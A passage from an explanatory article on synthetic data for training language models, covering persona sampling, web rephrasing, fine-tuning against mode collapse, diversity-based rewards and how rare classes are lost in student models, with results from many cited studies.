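When NVIDIA had a language model generate American personas without these statistics, even the personas' ages did not match the real distribution. Having a program choose the characteristics first avoids this error and the skewed shares seen earlier in personas that models invented.

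An outside audit supports the weights for basic characteristics. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* compares the million Korean records with official figures for 204 combinations of sex, age group and province. The total variation distance from the population register of April 2026 was 0.0181, so the share of any group defined by those three characteristics was off by at most 1.81 percentage points. The distance from the 2024 census of Korean nationals was 0.0056, so the result depends on the population chosen as the target. None of the 204 combinations was empty, so users can correct the weights as the population changes.

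A limit of 1.81 points is reassuring for large groups but not for small ones, since a group with a true share of 1% could disappear without exceeding it. Combinations of other characteristics are also less reliable. According to the Korean dataset's documentation, its makers treated some variables as independent because they had limited data. *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (2026) concludes that correct totals for each variable do not ensure correct combinations. For example, if 10% of people farm and half live in cities, drawing the two variables independently would make 5% of the generated population urban farmers.

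Even with correct weights, the personas in a cell can be too alike. NVIDIA gives a total of 6 million personas for *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025), but Greco and colleagues count one million records, so the larger figure appears to include several descriptions of each person. Realistic personas also don't guarantee realistic answers. In Powdthavee's study, models underestimated the variation in life satisfaction even when prompted with detailed profiles of real people.

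The same problem can affect training data built from the personas. OLMo 3's developers used the American set to generate about 220,000 instruction examples for the Think models, roughly a tenth of the 2.3 million used in fine-tuning. In Karouzos and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning still removed 62% of the base model's variety. The personas may have made the requests more varied without making the answers more varied.

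Filtering can also undo carefully chosen weights if it rejects some kinds of text more often than others. In one project, Greco and colleagues generated 300,000 database queries and kept only 96,500. They warn that filters can remove rare, difficult and dialect-specific examples, and recommend checking the rejected records as well as the accepted ones.

### Rephrasing the web

When developers have a model rewrite web pages for pre-training, the variety comes from the pages. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes two common rewriting styles, one that turns a page into clear, Wikipedia-like English and another that turns it into questions and answers. Niklaus and colleagues used their best rewriting method to produce a 486-billion-token dataset.

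If a developer rewrites every page once, each page keeps its share of the corpus. A page about an obscure river still makes up one page in a million, however rarely the generator would write about that river unprompted. *BeyondWeb* (2025) points out that a rephrasing model only has to transform knowledge, not supply it, and reports that models with higher benchmark scores did not produce better training data. Rephrasing can therefore preserve rare subjects in a corpus, but it cannot add subjects that the corpus lacks.

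The generator may change or drop rare details as it rewrites. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, measured this with a small model, OLMo 2 1B. They sorted 500 web texts and their rewritten versions into eight clusters by meaning. With the untrained rephraser, only 42.2% of cluster assignments stayed the same. After reinforcement learning that rewarded faithfulness to the source, quality and usefulness to the student, 99.2% stayed the same.

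Rewarding quality without faithfulness made the rephraser less faithful. On a scale of similarity to the original text, the untrained model averaged 0.68, the version trained without the faithfulness reward averaged 0.52, and the version trained with it averaged 0.75. Rewarding a rephraser only for good writing may therefore make it preserve less of the source.

Eight clusters are too few to show what happened to rare subjects, since an obscure river and a famous one would probably share a cluster. Comparing perplexity gives better evidence about the tail. The untrained rephraser's texts were more predictable than the originals and lacked their long tail of improbable text. Training the rephraser brought its perplexity distribution much closer to that of the originals, but Yu and Xiong acknowledge that a gap remained.

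When the untrained model turned pages into questions and answers, a judge rated only 34.8% of its results faithful to the source, compared with 96.1% after training. The trained model had an advantage because the same judge had supplied its rewards. On a separate check of named entities, the share of texts with a recall above 80% rose only from 62% to 76%.

Rewriting can also narrow the style of a corpus while preserving its subjects. *Recycling the Web* (2025) counts distinct pairs of adjacent words in equal amounts of text. Original web pages had the most, and pages rewritten with the paper's own method came a close second. The measure does not show whether the missing pairs came from errors or from dialect, and an instruction to write clear, well-structured English could remove both. *BeyondWeb* finds that student models gain less and less from synthetic data with too little variety of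 style, so developers have a reason to use several styles even when they don't need to represent the original population faithfully.

### When there is no suitable corpus

Grounding is hardest to use for the rare cases that most need it. Divekar and Durrett warn that a low-resource language may have no large collection of related documents. They suggest using documents from another language but did not test this. Such documents might supply more facts and names, but these would come from another country, with the same risk of an outsider's view that affects portrayals of minority groups.

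Text generated with a small retrieval corpus can train a useful classifier but still lack realistic variety. Student models trained on film reviews generated by retrieving from only 42,000 film plots reached 84.8% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for those trained on real reviews. The generated reviews repeated far more phrases than real ones (a self-BLEU of 62.9 against 27.9) and had less varied names (an entity entropy of 5.7 against 7.5).

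A shortage of real examples is easier to overcome than a shortage of documents. Divekar and Durrett had the generator write the examples used as search queries. Without any human examples, students averaged about 68% over the six tasks. Using five real examples per class to guide the generated queries raised the average to about 74%, compared with 77% for the full set of 50 to 100. All three figures are for retrieval without worked examples in the final prompt. Collecting a handful of real examples is therefore worthwhile for a developer who has a corpus but no labeled data.

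Real records also bring a privacy risk. A bank may have thousands of complaints from disabled customers but be unable to put them in prompts, because the generated letters could repeat names or medical details. Removing those details first reduces the risk but can also remove what made the complaints unusual.

A bank without usable complaints could still take the share of each subject from its published complaint statistics and ask disability organizations which problems their members report. That would improve the weights and add subjects the model might have missed. The wording and most of the details would still come from the model, so someone who knows the subject should read a sample from each small cell.

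## Retraining the generator to match a target population

Better prompts and source documents don't change the generator's own probabilities, but a developer with access to the model's weights can change them by fine-tuning it on real texts from the target distribution. Fine-tuning on enough real data should correct mode collapse if the collapse is a mismatch between what the model has learned and the population it has to imitate, but no amount of data will remove it if collapse is inherent in language models.

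For fine-tuning on examples, Skobelev and colleagues provide good evidence that the mismatch is correctable.

### Why a fine-tuned model can err in either direction

The three terms in the earlier formula for the expected collision ratio, R, arise because collision probability is a sum of squares, and the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance. If item i has a true share of pᵢ, and a model's probability for it, qᵢ, averages pᵢ + bᵢ over many training runs, the expected collision gap is

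E[C(q)] − C(p) = Σ Var(qᵢ) + Σ bᵢ² + 2Σ pᵢbᵢ

Only the last term, the alignment, can be negative, so a model can be too varied on average only if its errors favor rare items.

The target in the earlier example has shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a collision probability of 0.38. A model that has learned nothing assigns each item a share of one third. Its squared bias is 0.047 and its alignment is −0.093, so its collision probability is 0.333 and R is 0.88. Skobelev and colleagues call this over-dispersion. The example's concentrated model, with shares of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, has a squared bias of 0.135 and an alignment of 0.15, which together raise R to 1.75.

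Variance depends on how many examples bear on a particular context. For a simple model that just copies the shares it has observed,

E[R] = 1 + (N − 1)/n

where N is the target's effective number of choices and n is the number of examples for that context. With 100 equally likely choices, R averages 1.10 after 1,000 examples but 10.9 after 10. Neural networks don't follow this formula exactly, because they share what they learn across contexts. It still shows how a huge dataset can leave a model too repetitive about a subject that has only a few examples.

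The gap also cannot exceed the limit mentioned earlier, the square root of the KL divergence:

|C(q) − C(p)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

The proof treats a collision as a property of a pair of draws, so the collision probabilities of the model and target can differ by at most the total variation distance between their distributions of pairs. By Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most the square root of half the pairs' KL divergence. The divergence for pairs is twice that for single draws, so the bound is √KL(p‖q), where p is the target distribution and q is the model's. Fine-tuning minimizes cross-entropy, which on the target differs from KL(p‖q) only by a constant. If more data brings the loss close to its minimum, the collision gap must therefore shrink as well.

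### Artificial languages, surveys and programs

To measure each term separately, Skobelev and colleagues trained 20,000 small models, 100 at each of 100 sample sizes in each of two artificial languages. In one language, the models started from random weights, and their output was initially far too varied, with an average R of about 0.24. It was still too varied after training on the smallest samples, but too repetitive at most larger sizes. In the other language, the models had first learned to favor 32 common tokens, and R started at about 5.2. Even there, alignment never accounted for more than 31% of the excess repetition at any sample size where the excess was positive. Most of the excess came from variance and squared bias, which more data can reduce.

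The second experiment is the one in which four models answered opinion surveys as members of demographic groups. The surveys were the General Social Survey (GSS), the World Values Survey (WVS) and the American National Election Studies (ANES), with 473 questions in total, and the researchers read off the model's probability for each lettered answer. The table shows the median R before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on all the available training data:

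| | GSS, before | WVS, before | ANES, before | After, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 1.00–1.01 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 0.99–1.02 |

With more than about 3,000 examples, each one person's answer to one question, every median stayed within 10% of 1. Smaller datasets could do harm. On the GSS, for example, a small amount of fine-tuning raised Qwen3.5-2B's R to 2.22 before more data brought it back down.

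The answers also became more accurate. The median total variation distance from the human answers fell from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11. Training took 1.5 to 4.7 million examples. This comparison included human answers that the models had trained on. For respondents held out of training, the median R was 1.03 to 1.08 and the distance was 0.19 to 0.28. Some of that distance is noise, because many of these comparisons included only a handful of people.

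The third experiment tested whole texts. For each coding-contest problem, Skobelev and colleagues compared the structure of accepted Python solutions submitted by people with that of 32 generated programs. On the same problems before and after fine-tuning, median R changed from 1.64 to 0.97 for Gemma 3 4B, from 1.04 to 0.97 for Gemma 2 2B, from 0.74 to 0.92 for Qwen3.5-2B and from 0.84 to 1.00 for Qwen3.5-4B.

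The two Qwen models therefore started below the target and moved toward it, but their starting values are doubtful because the comparison includes only programs with valid Python syntax. Before fine-tuning, 13.5% of Qwen3.5-4B's outputs met that condition, compared with 89.7% afterward. The artificial languages provide clearer evidence of over-dispersion.

### How far the correction reaches

Fine-tuning can help with questions that were not in the training data. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) reports errors 32% to 46% lower than those of the best alternative methods on unseen topics, and 39% to 42% lower on a different family of surveys. Fine-tuned models may handle new populations better than new questions. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025), they did slightly better on unseen countries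 than on unseen questions.

There is much less evidence for small groups. Skobelev and colleagues needed at least 60 respondents per question to estimate how often people agree, and only 345 of the 2,512 demographic groups in the GSS had that many. Nobody knows how well the models learned the other 86%, the groups a developer would most want a model to fill in data for.

A good overall fit also doesn't rule out under-representation of rare categories. Cutting a 1% category to a tenth of its true share adds only about 0.014 to the KL divergence, and the fine-tuned survey models still had median divergences of 0.012 to 0.045. A model that looks well fitted could therefore contain an error of this size. The bound doesn't help detect it, because a divergence of 0.014 allows a collision gap of up to 0.12, while losing most of a 1% category typically produces a gap of a few thousandths or less.

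For long texts, the bound is usually too loose to rule anything out. KL divergence adds up over tokens, so an average of 0.01 per token comes to 2 over a 200-token complaint. The bound then limits the gap between the two collision probabilities to 1.41, but that gap can never exceed 1.

A developer could also reach the right R without fixing the proportions, most easily by adjusting the temperature. Skobelev and colleagues give an example with six possible outputs:

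| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 30% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 25% | 30% |
| Model | 50% | 25% | 12% | 7% | 4% | 2% |

The target's effective number is 4 and the model's is 3. Applying a temperature of about 1.5 to these probabilities raises the model's number to 4, so R is 1. But the sixth output would still have a share of less than 5%, because temperature never changes how the outputs rank by probability, whereas fine-tuning on real data can.

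Preference tuning can undo the correction. Its objective has an optimum of its own, π\*, which need not match the target, so the remaining gap has two parts:

E[C(q)] − C(p) = (E[C(q)] − C(π\*)) + (C(π\*) − C(p))

More preference data can reduce the first part but not the second. If a bank fine-tunes a generator on real complaints and then tunes it toward letters that raters like, the second step could bring back the stock letter about blocked cards.

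### When the fine-tuning data is narrow

Ordinary instruction tuning often reduces variety, even though it uses the same kind of training. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) fine-tuned six models on Alpaca, a general set of instructions with example answers. On a set of short prompts, repetition between answers to the same prompt rose in all six models.

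This fits Skobelev and colleagues' results if fine-tuning moves a model toward whatever variety its training data has. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* by fine-tuning models on about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. Models trained on fewer topics wrote less varied stories. Adding more general instruction data lowered diversity further, so more data corrects a generator only if it comes from the target population.

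Klypa and Cherednichenko tried to limit the damage by changing the training loss. The standard loss for a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives it. Focal loss multiplies this by (1 − p)^γ. With γ = 2, a token that the model already gives 90% has a weight of 0.01, while one it gives 10% has a weight of 0.81, so training concentrates on patterns the model has not yet learned. Another method, GEM, in effect computes the loss on a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities. The copy learns to fit the examples, and the model's own probabilities stay flatter. Their TOFU loss combines the two ideas. These are the results for Mistral 12B on the short prompts, where a lower self-BLEU means less repetition:

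| Training | Self-BLEU | Quality (0–5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 12.7 | 3.8 |
| Standard loss | 44.5 | 4.2 |
| Focal loss | 29.3 | 4.1 |
| GEM | 27.7 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 21.2 | 4.0 |

TOFU prevented nearly three-quarters of the increase in repetition, with a small loss of quality. A more aggressive objective, λ-PR, reduced self-BLEU to 2.9, but quality fell to 2.0.

The drop in quality can be larger in math. After training with TOFU, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 88.0% of school math problems in at least one of several attempts, up from 81.7% with the standard loss. But only 46.8% of all attempts were correct, down from 60.1%. The change is worthwhile for a developer who can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. Without that check, more than half of the resulting solutions would be wrong.

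### Keeping the base model's choice of subjects

Springer and colleagues separate what a text is about from how it is written, so that post-training changes only the writing. Their method, annotation-anchored training, has three stages:

1. Before pre-training, another language model labels each passage with short tags for features such as its topic, people and location. The new model learns to write the tags and then the passage.
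2. In fine-tuning, each example answer also has tags, but the loss ignores them. The model learns how to write an answer for given tags while its probabilities for the tags themselves stay close to those from pre-training.
3. When someone uses the model, it first writes tags and then an answer to fit them. A program removes the tags.

One model, asked only for a story beginning "Once upon a time", produced tags for Baghdad and a person called Mir Hussein, then wrote a story that included him.

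The researchers measured variety by the average entropy of eight features of the stories, including the setting and the main character's name. For models with 2.5 billion parameters, the base model scored 8.56, a model with standard fine-tuning 6.88 and the annotation-trained model 8.30. The annotation-trained model closed about 85% of the gap between standard fine-tuning and the base model. Its average accuracy on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning was 62.3%, compared with 62.4% for standard fine-tuning.

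Both the pre-training tags and the tags written before each answer are necessary, so developers cannot add the method to an existing model by fine-tuning alone. When the 2.5-billion-parameter model answered without writing tags first, its score dropped to 7.01. Labeling the pre-training text took about three days on a machine with eight H100 chips, longer than the two days needed to pre-train the model. Developers can reuse the labels for larger models.

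The method preserves the mix of subjects from pre-training, which may not be the mix a developer wants. In the test with a limited range of stories, that narrow range affected annotation-trained models much less. If the fine-tuning data had been a representative sample of a bank's complaints, the same resistance would have kept the model from learning how common each subject was.

### Rewarding answers for being different

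Reinforcement learning can make variety part of the reward. In *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), a model answers each prompt six times, under the system prompts "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". A reward model scores each answer's quality. If the score passes a threshold set from the original model's answers to the same prompt, the answer also earns a bonus proportional to its distance from the most similar of the other five. Penalties discourage excessive length and switching languages.

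Training Qwen3-8B raised the average embedding distance between its answers to open-ended prompts from 0.132 to 0.482. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, up from 18 before training. Its average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, tested without the roles, rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. The distance rose only from 0.155 to 0.176 when the model had to propose titles and abstracts for future scientific papers. A version that wrote out its reasoning reached a distance of 0.909 on the open-ended prompts, but its quality score on another creative benchmark fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

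The quality threshold is essential. A model rewarded only for being different scored 10.7% on the standard benchmarks when it used the roles, compared with 71.6% for a model trained with the full reward. Two passes through the 10,000 training prompts took about 24 hours on four H200 chips, and the main Qwen model had four passes. This takes far less compute than pre-training a new model, but the method adds no new text, so the variety it can produce depends on what the original model learned.

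The reward, like a penalty on every repeated name, does not depend on how common an answer should be. When asked six times for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* every time. The trained model named six different books, including *The Night Fire*, a crime novel that probably appears on few such lists.

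## What happens to a model trained once on such data

A student model can stop recognizing a rare class while its average accuracy stays the same or even rises. Suppose the bank trains two complaint sorters, one on real complaints and one on synthetic ones, and tests both on the same 1,000 real complaints:

| | Complaints in the test | Right, trained on real data | Right, trained on synthetic data |
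|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 600 | 540 (90%) | 552 (92%) |
| Fees | 390 | 351 (90%) | 351 (90%) |
| Access | 10 | 8 (80%) | 1 (10%) |
| All complaints | 1,000 | 899 (89.9%) | 904 (90.4%) |
| Average of the three classes | | 86.7% | 64.0% |

The second student gets 12 more card complaints right and 7 fewer access complaints, so its overall accuracy is half a point higher. But it misses nine out of ten access complaints. The macro average in the last row shows this problem because it gives small classes the same weight as large ones.

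Measuring accuracy for each class requires a large test set. With only 10 access complaints, a measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 13 points. Reducing that to 4 points takes 100 access complaints. To get that many, the bank would need a random test set of about 10,000 complaints, unless it deliberately collected extra access complaints.

### How a rare class gets lost

A well-trained classifier in effect weighs how common each class was in training and how typical the text is of that class. If access complaints are 1% of the training data, the classifier labels a text "access" only if the text is more than 99 times as likely among access complaints as among the others. If the generator has cut their share to 0.1%, the threshold rises to 999 times, so the classifier assigns borderline cases to the common classes.

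Giving the rare examples more weight corrects this error, but it doesn't make up for a lack of variety among them. If every synthetic complaint labeled "access" is about ramps, a real access complaint about Braille statements will be unlike any "access" example the student model was trained on.

Generated malware records seem to have had this problem. *LLM-Generated Samples for Android Malware Detection* (2025) covers three families of malicious apps, and the damage from training only on synthetic data varied widely among them. Detectors trained this way found only 29% to 49% of the real BankBot samples, although 93% to 100% of the apps they flagged as BankBot were correctly identified. They found 61% to 79% of the Airpush samples and did little better than chance on Locker. Detectors trained on real data had accuracies of 97% to 99% across the three families.

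Macro averages can also reveal differences between students with similar overall accuracy. In *MisSynth* (2025), four students learned to classify logical fallacies, each from a different generator's data. Their accuracy varied by 3.3 points (73.1% to 76.4%), while their macro-F1 varied by 8.4 points (0.621 to 0.705), so the choice of generator probably mattered most for the less common fallacies.

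Training on synthetic data can hurt performance on hard cases, as it can on rare classes. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) trained student models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Those trained on synthetic data did almost as well on the general task as those trained on the original data, but they did worse on a harder test of pairs that share most of their words, such as "The bank sued the customer" and "The customer sued the bank". Shared words were a more reliable sign of a "yes" in the synthetic data than in the original, so training on it rewarded the students more for relying on them. The paper concludes that this probably wouldn't cause serious problems with ordinary, unfiltered synthetic data.

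### More varied training data

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, generated training datasets at seven levels of diversity for two tasks, answering questions about long stories and completing short ones. They lowered diversity by replacing some questions with paraphrases of others in the first task and by using fewer seed topics in the second. Each dataset had about 30,000 examples, roughly as many as the real dataset. They then fine-tuned three student models, with 124 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and measured their loss on real text.

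Student models generally did better with more varied data, but no generated dataset was as good as the real one, not even the story sets with more varied wording than real stories. Those sets had KL divergences from the target of 2.5 to 3.0, compared with about 0.01 for the questions, and the divergence mostly rose with diversity. The added topics apparently made the stories more varied partly by making them less like the real ones.

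The benefit of diversity was also less consistent than the main result suggests. When Zhu, Lin and colleagues repeated the question task with different dataset sizes, the smallest student got worse as the questions became more varied, and the 1-billion-parameter student improved at first, then got worse.

They also tested two ways of combining real and generated data. When generated examples replaced real ones in a dataset of fixed size, performance fell steadily, and even a 10% share of generated examples raised the loss. When they kept about 2,000 real examples and added generated ones, the question-answering students improved, although the 1-billion-parameter student got worse again once 80% of the data was generated. The less varied questions helped this student more than the varied ones. Adding stories gradually made the students worse, probably because the stories were so unlike the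 target.

All these results are average losses. Nobody can tell from them which kinds of question or story the students handled badly.

### Easy, ambiguous and hard examples

Repetitive examples should be easy to learn. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, tested this by recording how a student model's predictions changed during training. For each example, they calculated the average probability the student assigned to the correct label (confidence) and how much that probability fluctuated (variability). An easy example has high confidence and low variability, a hard one has low confidence and low variability, and an ambiguous one has high variability.

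They compared four prompts, using six open models as generators:

| Prompt | What it contained |
|---|---|
| Naive | The task and the average text length |
| Exemplified | Also two human-written examples |
| Difficulty-aware | Two easy, two ambiguous and two hard examples |
| Ambiguous-targeted | The same examples, and a request for ambiguous ones |

Asking for ambiguous examples did not reliably produce them, and a more elaborate prompt did not move the data further from the data produced by the naive prompt. For the two classification tasks, most synthetic datasets were easier than the human one. With the difficulty-aware prompt, Gemma 3 27B produced no hard examples for classifying emotions in tweets.

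The students trained on synthetic data did much worse on human text. On a sentiment test with five possible ratings, they scored between 38.3% and 43.0%, compared with 58.1% for a student trained on human data. Lago and colleagues had already removed near-duplicates from the synthetic data. Because of this filtering and the low diversity of the output, they often had to generate 3 to 25 times as much text as they needed.

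They also trained students on selected thirds of each dataset. The third with the highest confidence was a good training set for human-written data but generally a poor one for synthetic data. A plausible explanation is that easy human examples still differ from one another in ways that help the student learn, while easy synthetic examples repeat the same signals. Training on only the hard examples also generally gave weak results, and some of those examples may have been mislabeled.

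### One generator or several

*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, by Schaffelder and Gatt, tests whether several generators make better training data than one. They started from Dolly, a set of about 15,000 requests with answers written by people, and replaced the human answers with generated ones. In one version, a single Llama 3.1 model wrote all the answers. In another, four models of similar size shared the work, including the same Llama model. Schaffelder and Gatt fine-tuned two students on these datasets and measured their perplexity (lower is better) on human answers they had not seen:

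| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.33 | 5.94 |
| One generator | 11.04 | 5.86 |
| Four generators | 6.88 | 4.42 |
| People | 4.34 | 3.68 |

Using four generators instead of one closed 62% of the gap with human data for the smaller student and 66% for the larger one. The smaller student got worse at predicting human text when it trained on its own answers.

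This doesn't show that the number of generators matters by itself. In both columns, the single generator was the student's own starting model, so the students with four generators could also benefit from learning from other models. A single generator from another family might have given some of the same benefit, but Schaffelder and Gatt did not test one. Length may also have played a role, since the human answers averaged 79 tokens and the generated ones 243.

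The evidence on the variety of the students' own output is weaker. The 70B student's answers shared fewer phrases with each other after training on data from four generators than from one (diversity scores of 58.9 and 55.1), and human data gave the highest score, 61.5. For the 8B student the order was reversed, with 53.7 for one generator, 53.0 for four and 52.1 for human data. Diversity of meaning did not differ significantly.

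After training on human answers, the 8B student gave seriously harmful answers to a set of harmful requests 47% of the time, compared with 2% to 4% after training on synthetic answers. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that training on human text changes the model more and so erases more of its earlier safety training.

### Mixing synthetic and web text in pre-training

Pre-training results depend heavily on how the synthetic text was made. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens of text. They compared ordinary web pages with two kinds of synthetic text. One was rephrased web pages, and the other was textbook chapters that a model wrote from a few keywords. The measure was the average loss on a range of English texts:

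| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| All rephrased | No better, and worse for larger models |
| One-third rephrased | Reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster with large data budgets |
| All textbooks | Clearly worse |
| Two-thirds textbooks | Worse |
| One-third textbooks | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

In a finer search, the best share of pages rewritten in clear, Wikipedia-like English was consistently about 30%. For pages turned into questions and answers, the best share fell from about 50% in small training runs toward 30% in larger ones. Small runs often did best with less than 5% textbooks. Text rephrased by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was better training data than text rephrased by a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter version did no better than the 8-billion-parameter model, and its Wikipedia-like text was worse.

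The web text in this comparison was unfiltered, so some of the gain from rephrasing may have come from cleaning up bad pages. A developer who starts with carefully filtered web text might gain less.

Kang and colleagues also found that models had a high loss on words that were common in the test texts but rare or missing in the training text, such as some Danish and Turkish words. No training set covered all of these words. The web pages had the widest range of words, slightly wider than the synthetic text, and the word frequencies closest to the test texts, yet they did not produce the best models. In an average, better performance on common text can outweigh worse performance on rare words.

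### Collapse in a single round

*How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found harm from synthetic text in general. The researchers pre-trained small models on 50 billion tokens each, mixing human text from the Dolma collection with Cosmopedia, a synthetic collection written by the model Mixtral. Perplexity on human text rose as the synthetic share grew. They call this non-iterative model collapse because it takes only one round of training.

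Their results for 22 kinds of text come closer than most to showing who or what loses out. The table gives perplexities for GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters:

| Test text | Trained on human text | Trained on synthetic text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers (PubMed Central) | 15.5 | 23.9 | 1.5 |
| Wikipedia | 24.3 | 46.1 | 1.9 |
| Hacker News discussions | 32.5 | 88.0 | 2.7 |
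| Enron emails | 23.5 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 30.7 | 129.8 | 4.2 |

The model's performance worsened least on biomedical papers and most on the multilingual parliamentary proceedings, among the 22 text collections tested. It also did badly on informal writing. With the smallest synthetic share tested, perplexity improved slightly on two collections of scientific papers but worsened from 30.7 to 35.0 on the parliamentary proceedings.

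To explain the damage, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues had Llama 3 8B calculate the perplexity of the training texts. Human texts had perplexities from about 1 to over 100, with a long tail of surprising texts. Nearly all the synthetic texts were below 14, and they used certain two-word phrases far too often.

Selecting the synthetic texts whose words and phrases most resembled those in human text did not improve the student models much. Selection can change the proportions in a dataset, but it can't add the rare examples the dataset lacks.

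These results agree with those of Kang and colleagues on training with textbook-style text alone, but not on mixtures. In Kang and colleagues' larger study, a mixture containing one-third textbook-style text eventually beat web text. The quality of the human text may explain the difference. Kang and colleagues replaced unfiltered web pages, while Zhu, Cheng and colleagues replaced text from a curated collection, so their models lost better training data. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues also used smaller models.

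Chen, Waheed and colleagues (2024), in *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data*, pre-trained models with 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters on real and synthetic text. They measured the diversity of the synthetic text by using a language model to sort samples of it into groups, and found that models trained on datasets with higher diversity scores had higher average accuracy. More topics helped, as did asking for different styles and audiences, but generating too many texts on each topic eventually reduced both diversity and accuracy.

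Chen and colleagues also found that too much synthetic text was harmful. With 34 billion real tokens, accuracy generally rose until the synthetic text reached 20 billion tokens, and it dropped sharply beyond 34 billion. But they had only 12.9 billion different synthetic tokens, so the models given the most synthetic text were trained on the same texts several times. That repetition may have contributed to the drop as much as the synthetic share did.

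### Editing human text instead of generating it

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues propose keeping human text and changing only its most predictable tokens. Their method, token-level editing, has three steps:

1. A language model reads a human text and calculates the probability of each token given the ones before it.
2. Wherever that probability is at least 0.99, a program draws a new token from the model's eight most likely candidates.
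3. All other tokens stay as they are.

In "The branch has no Braille statements", the word "Braille" would have a low probability, so the method would keep it. The method needs only one pass through the text, which takes much less compute than generating a new text.

There must be very few edits. If the program draws tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities, it picks the original token again at least 99% of the time. In the biomedical texts that Zhu, Cheng and colleagues used, 27% of tokens had a probability of 0.9 or more, so fewer than about 0.3% of all tokens would change.

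The gains were mostly small. Continuing OLMo 1B's pre-training on edited instead of original text raised its average score from 38.8 to 40.9 in biomedicine, from 47.9 to 50.2 in finance and from 16.3 to 16.6 in math. For Llama 3 8B, the gains were 0.4 points in biomedicine and 0.8 in finance. Editing raised some individual test scores and lowered others. On one set of biomedical questions, OLMo's score rose by 6.5 points and Llama's fell by 3.8.

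The editing method preserves the long tail of a human corpus because it leaves nearly all of the corpus unchanged. It can't help a developer who starts with too few examples of a rare class. The paper proves that editing prevents collapse in a simple linear model trained over repeated rounds.

### When synthetic examples help a rare class

The size of the real dataset makes a large difference. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026), in *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*, trained classifiers to assign 64 labels to patents for assistive technology, such as hearing aids and autonomous wheelchairs. In the smallest setting they had only 165 real patents, and the median label had three examples. Adding synthetic text raised the score of one student from 0.120 to 0.702. (The score is micro-F1, which pools all the labels, so common ones count for more.)

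Copying real data accounted for about 96% of that gain. When Yousefiramandi and Cooney repeated the 165 real patents until the dataset was equally large, the score was 0.678, and the synthetic text added only 0.024 to that. The improvement from synthetic text extended to rare labels, keeping at least 86% of its size when they scored only the 58 narrow categories and left out the six broad ones.

Synthetic data helped less when more real data was available, and the most useful kind of synthetic data also changed. With 165 real patents, the synthetic sets least like real patents helped most, probably because they were also the largest, but with 1,409 real patents, the most realistic sets did. A developer with very little real data may therefore be right to generate a lot of imperfect text, but the same text could be a poor choice once more real examples are available.

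*Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) describes a similar limit for languages with little text. When examples were very scarce, synthetic ones were about as useful as human-labeled ones. As the number of examples grew, the benefit of synthetic ones soon leveled off because they were less varied and less informative.

Rare classes in a larger dataset are a harder test. *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (Inoshita, 2026) compared 11 ways of adding examples to seven datasets, some balanced and some extremely uneven. One method, EmbSMOTE, uses no language model. It finds a point between the embeddings of two examples of a rare class, then duplicates the real example from that class nearest to the point. No LLM method did significantly better than EmbSMOTE. The LLM methods' disadvantage grew as the classes became more uneven, reaching about 0.063 in macro-F1 on a dataset with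 28 emotions, where the most common class had over 500 times as many examples as the rarest.

The number of unique texts in the added data had almost no relation to the students' scores. Scores depended instead on whether new examples stayed within the region of embedding space that their class occupied in the real data. A generated "grief" message that reads more like "sadness" adds variety but teaches the student the wrong boundary. Inoshita used generators with only 8 billion parameters, and stronger ones may follow the classes better. Even so, a developer should try copying or reweighting the real examples first, since both take little extra work or compute.

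The mixing ratio also matters. For a fixed total number of examples, the patent classifiers did best with about 20% to 30% real data and 70% to 80% synthetic, and did very badly with synthetic data alone. Pre-training worked better with roughly the opposite mixture, about 30% synthetic text. These results are largely compatible, because the real patent data was the same 165 documents repeated, while the pre-training runs had billions of different real tokens.

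Grounding helps only if there are enough sources. Rephrased web pages, each with its own source, worked better in pre-training than textbooks written from keywords. But the students got steadily worse as the number of paraphrases of the 165 patents grew, because every new text repeated the content of an old one.

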